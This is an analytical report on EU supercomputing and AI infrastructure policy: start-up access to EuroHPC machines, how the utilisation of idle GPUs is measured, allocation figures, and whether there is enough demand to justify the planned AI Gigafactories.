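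Some companies have used the system successfully. IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* reports that Özgür Uğur of NewMind AI, a Turkish company, won the best paper award at EuroHPC JU's 2025 user conference for work on AI tools for lawyers. The project used 400 node-hours on Karolina, the Czech centre's supercomputer, obtained through an older route for short tests. Four start-ups also won 8 million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo in an EU competition, according to EuroHPC JU (2025). But prize-winners are the users least likely to complain, and both accounts come from organisations that provide the machines. Neither gives the firms' waiting times.

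Cyfronet does not try to match the speed of commercial clouds, and leaves them the customers who want the fastest and simplest access, whom Interface calls "credit-card-and-go" customers. It targets start-ups that have sensitive data or want to develop a product before selling shares to investors. Once the product succeeds, Cyfronet expects the firm to move to a commercial cloud or its own hardware and make room for another start-up.

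By that standard, Levels was the wrong customer, since he wanted to rent GPUs at once and run AI in a live business. The division of labour is sensible, given how supercomputers work. However, EuroHPC JU advertises free computing power to small firms and start-ups in general, so founders can easily expect a cloud service. Because the plan also relies on firms being able to leave, the incompatible software is a bigger problem than a few days' wait for approval.

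## The objections that machines stand idle and that few firms need them

Faster access would achieve little if few people wanted the machines. Some critics suspect that public supercomputers stand idle for much of the time, and others that Europe has too few AI firms to fill the larger sites it is planning. Measuring the use of existing computers could settle the first complaint, but the second depends on forecasts because it is mostly about the planned AI Gigafactories.

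### Three kinds of unused time

Utilisation is the share of available computing time in which a machine is running users' work. It can be low because the EU or the host country has not awarded all the hours, or because users do not use the hours they were awarded, for example if their software is not ready in time. A job may also reserve a GPU but leave it idle while it loads data or waits for other GPUs, and that time still counts as use.

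These losses multiply. In an invented example, a machine has 100 GPU-hours to offer. If its owners award 80% of them and users run jobs for 75% of what they receive, jobs occupy the machine for 60 hours. If the GPUs calculate for only half of that time, they do 30 hours of work. A critic could correctly call this machine 20%, 40% or 70% idle, depending on whether they count the hours not awarded, the hours without jobs or the hours without calculation.

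The remedies differ too. Unawarded hours point to a lack of good applications, or to rules that keep users out, as state aid law may do with Poland's national half. If users leave awarded hours unused, a centre can give them more help or reassign the hours. Idle GPUs inside a running job are mainly a software problem.

No centre should aim for 100% utilisation. Machines need maintenance, and a scheduler sometimes has to keep servers empty until it has enough of them for a large job. GPUs can therefore be idle even when the queue is long. Centres also need some spare capacity for firms that want to start within days, so very high utilisation would make the access problem worse.

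### No clear figure for the European machines

The critics give few numbers. Kyosovska and Renda raise a worry about the future when they ask in their full title whether the sites will become "cathedrals in the desert", an Italian expression for grand public projects in places that cannot use them. Garcia Lopez and colleagues' objection to separate supercomputer and cloud hardware concerns design rather than use. *Federated Compute for Europe (EuroAI)*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, assumes that computing centres have spare capacity.

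No utilisation rate is readily available for LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 or JUPITER. If EuroHPC JU has published one, it is most likely in the activity report for 2025, dated 30 June 2026 on its *Publications* page.

EuroHPC JU's total of 145 million node-hours does not show how much the machines are used, because it counts time awarded and combines servers with and without GPUs. In January 2026 EuroHPC JU had 7,869 servers with GPUs and 15,597 without. Running continuously, they would provide about 206 million node-hours a year. EuroHPC JU allocates roughly 35% to 50% of a machine's time, or 72 to 103 million of those hours. Its awards over four years therefore equal one and a half to two years of its current share. Several of the largest machines opened well after 2021, so the network was much smaller for part of that period, which makes the awards look low against current capacity.

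EuroHPC JU's awards also exclude the national share of capacity. On Karolina, for example, IT4Innovations reserves 35% of the capacity for EuroHPC JU's calls, so even a complete record of those projects would show little about the use of the other 65%.

Figures for hours used are rare. In one presentation, EuroHPC JU reported that Destination Earth, an EU project that simulates the planet's weather and climate, used about 6.5 million node-hours on ordinary processors and 4.2 million on GPUs between 2023 and 2025. That is heavy use by one public project, but without knowing how many hours it was awarded, nobody can calculate what share of them it used.

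The claim that the machines are full is no better documented. CSC's *Report of the board of directors and financial statements 2024* (2025) describes LUMI as widely used in climate research and AI, and a European Commission evaluation calls EuroHPC JU's infrastructure "demand-oriented". Both organisations run or fund the systems they describe, and neither phrase is a measurement. To show that demand exceeds supply, EuroHPC JU would have to compare the hours requested with the hours available, but its tables of awards list only successful projects.

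In its report on the EU's joint undertakings for 2024, the European Court of Auditors found that EuroHPC JU made only 19% of the payments it had budgeted for investments under one EU programme. This figure measures spending, not how much the supercomputers were used. EuroHPC JU had cancelled or postponed other purchases to pay for the first AI Factories. The auditors also found that its private members had contributed €2.8 million towards a target of €900 million. They blame the funding rules, which exclude those members from buying supercomputers or setting up AI Factories, so the shortfall does not necessarily reflect a lack of interest from industry.

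### GPUs that jobs reserve but barely use

Delta, a public supercomputer in Illinois, gives some idea of how large this loss can be. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) reports that its average GPU utilisation was about 51% for A100 chips, 40% for A40s and 20% for H100s. Some H100s had no jobs, partly because the centre had only recently installed them. JUPITER, Daedalus and Arrhenius are also new, so low utilisation in their first months would not mean much.

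On Polaris, another American machine, each job gets all four GPUs in every server it reserves. *Extracting Practical, Actionable Energy Insights from Supercomputer Telemetry and Logs* (2025) found that about 75% of jobs used their GPUs for at most half of their running time. That measure is generous because it counts a GPU as busy whenever any program is running on it, however little of the chip the program uses. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) measured activity inside the chips of one GPU cluster. Half of the jobs there used less than 5% of the GPU's computing units on average, and over 70% of jobs used less than 20% of its memory.

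The figures for Polaris and the cluster count jobs rather than hours, so a five-minute test counts as much as a week-long training run. People usually take more care over long runs, so the share of hours lost is probably smaller. European machines may do better or worse, but they probably have the same problem because they also let a job keep its servers until it ends.

Letting several jobs share a GPU would recover some of the lost time, but the jobs would have to fit into the same memory. Some of the start-ups an AI Factory wants to attract also have sensitive data and ask for strict separation from other users.

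### How much computing time firms get

A November 2024 presentation by EuroHPC JU breaks down 90 million node-hours by access route:

| Route | Projects | Node-hours awarded | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme scale | 75 | 63 million | 70% |
| Regular | 189 | 26 million | 29% |
| AI and data-intensive | 25 | 1 million | 1% |

The 1% figure does not measure industry's share. The AI route was open to public bodies as well as firms, and firms could also apply for regular access, as IT4Innovations' *Gain access to European supercomputers including Karolina* explains. The GPU servers on LUMI and Leonardo have four GPUs each, so the four start-ups that won 8 million GPU-hours in an EU competition received the equivalent of about 2 million node-hours, twice the total for the AI route.

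The table also predates the fast industrial routes. EuroHPC JU set a 30% limit for those routes, but that figure doesn't show how much time firms have taken up. Still, firms and public bodies together took very little computing time through the route meant for AI. Perhaps they didn't need it, didn't know about it, or didn't think it was worth the paperwork.

The new AI machines will need more industrial users, but not an enormous number. Luxembourg's 1,008 GPUs can provide about 8.8 million GPU-hours a year, so about 177 of the largest Fast Lane awards a year would fill the machine. Finding enough demand would be much harder for a large AI Gigafactory, which at its final minimum size of 100,000 H100 equivalents would need about 17,500 such awards a year.

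### Who would fill a Gigafactory?

Hess and Sieker (2025) wrote *Built for Purpose* for Interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. They argue that the Commission treats a shortage of computing power as the main reason Europe lags in AI, and pays too little attention to who would use more of it.

Hess and Sieker divide users into two groups. Leading AI labs, such as OpenAI, Google and xAI, need hundreds or thousands of GPUs for weeks at a time. All other users, including start-ups, established companies and universities, have low to moderate demand, from a single GPU to a few dozen for hours or days. They conclude that only the leading labs generate the very large workloads for which the EU designed the Gigafactories.

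To see where those labs are, they counted the AI models whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4. By October 2025 there were 36, of which American labs had trained 28. The only two from Europe were Mistral's. The count is more than a year old and partly based on estimates, because many labs do not disclose these figures, but Europe would need several new labs of Mistral's size to change the conclusion.

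Hess and Sieker describe two ways to run a Gigafactory. In the anchor customer model, one or a few very large customers commit to most of the capacity before it opens, as OpenAI has done with data centres in the US. In the multi-client model, the operator rents to many smaller users. Hess and Sieker consider the anchor model very unlikely in Europe, because Mistral is the only candidate, and recommend the multi-client model.

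With that choice, a Gigafactory would probably no longer train the largest models, which was its original purpose. It would compete for users with the AI Factories and with "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in GPUs and are often cheap. Some neoclouds, such as Nebius and Nscale, are European, so a Gigafactory could not win customers just by being European. Hess and Sieker suggest that it offer more support instead of trying to beat neoclouds on price.

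Their argument does not apply to the AI Factories, which the EU set up for smaller users. Hess and Sieker even think that the existing AI Factories cannot adequately meet those users' commercial needs. Interface also found demand in its interviews in Poland, though it was concentrated in a few sectors.

### Mistral's plans and the missing business plan

Mistral may not need a Gigafactory either. In October 2025 Hess and Sieker listed a site at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, that the neocloud Fluidstack planned to build with Mistral as its customer. The site was to have 500,000 H100 equivalents in 2026, five-sixths of the combined minimum for all seven Gigafactories, and a gigawatt of power by 2028. Hess and Sieker warn that many such projects have not got beyond an announcement, but a lab that secures even part of this capacity has less reason to rent from a public scheme.

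Foreign labs are not a dependable substitute. OpenAI was due to be the customer for a site in Norway with 100,000 H100 equivalents. According to Interface, OpenAI paused a British data centre project in April 2026, citing electricity costs and uncertain regulation, and pulled back from the Norwegian investment soon afterwards.

Politicians have raised the same doubts. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reported that legislators and experts were unsure whether the plan was big enough or aimed at the right use. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the European Parliament, has asked what the business plan is.

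Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) examines the July 2026 call for tenders, which gives part of an answer. The EU and participating states will commit in advance to buying computing time, and the EU's purchases may be worth up to 17% of the cost of the computing infrastructure. If the states only match that, public buyers will cover at most about a third of the cost, and the operator will have to earn the rest from other customers.

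Bidders must show that such customers exist, for example with letters of intent or signed contracts, much as Hess and Sieker had recommended. The customers need not be European, and large American cloud companies may act as anchor customers. The services these companies run at the site may be exempt from some of its sovereignty rules. A bidder that relies on a few large customers has to explain how it will find more in Europe, and by when.

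Open Future finds it contradictory that the EU wants the Gigafactories to reduce its dependence on American technology companies but may need those companies to fill them. It cites a Commission estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will account for about 65% of demand for data centres in Europe by 2028. *The AI Gigafactory*, a commentary, objects that private partners will get most of the capacity while the EU becomes a minority tenant.

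Open Future objects more broadly that the EU is guaranteeing demand before European users have shown that they need sites this large. In its view, this pushes European AI towards models that require such sites. The risk is real, and a site that leased most of its chips to Microsoft would confirm the objection, but contracts with European hospitals, manufacturers and AI developers would answer much of it.

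### Interest, sovereignty and future demand

The interest that 76 groups expressed in the Gigafactories is weak evidence of demand, although von der Leyen called the response "overwhelming". The groups were offering to build or host sites, and an expression of interest commits nobody to buying GPU-hours. A landowner or equipment supplier can profit from a site that later stands half empty, especially if public buyers have guaranteed part of its income. A bid backed by private money is better evidence, because the investors lose money if the chips stay idle, and signed contracts with users are better still.

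Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier has defended the plan by arguing that Europe needs computing power under European law. In its legal proposal, the Commission similarly argues that public investment should allow Europeans to develop and use the next generation of AI models in Europe. These arguments could justify paying for some spare capacity as insurance against losing access to American services. But firms may not choose that capacity when they have an alternative, and the Polish interviews suggest that many would not insist on it.

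Supplying computing time may also create demand for it. A start-up that gets free time can try an idea it could not otherwise afford, and may become a paying customer if the product succeeds. The AI Factories are a fairly cheap way to test whether this happens. If firms leave free hours unclaimed, they are unlikely to pay for time at a Gigafactory. Heavy use would be encouraging, but it would not show how many firms would stay once they had to pay.

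Waiting for demand is expensive because AI chips become outdated quickly. A Gigafactory that took several years to attract customers would be offering them old hardware. Building in two phases limits the potential loss, provided that the EU and its partners check how much phase 1 is used before they pay for phase 2.
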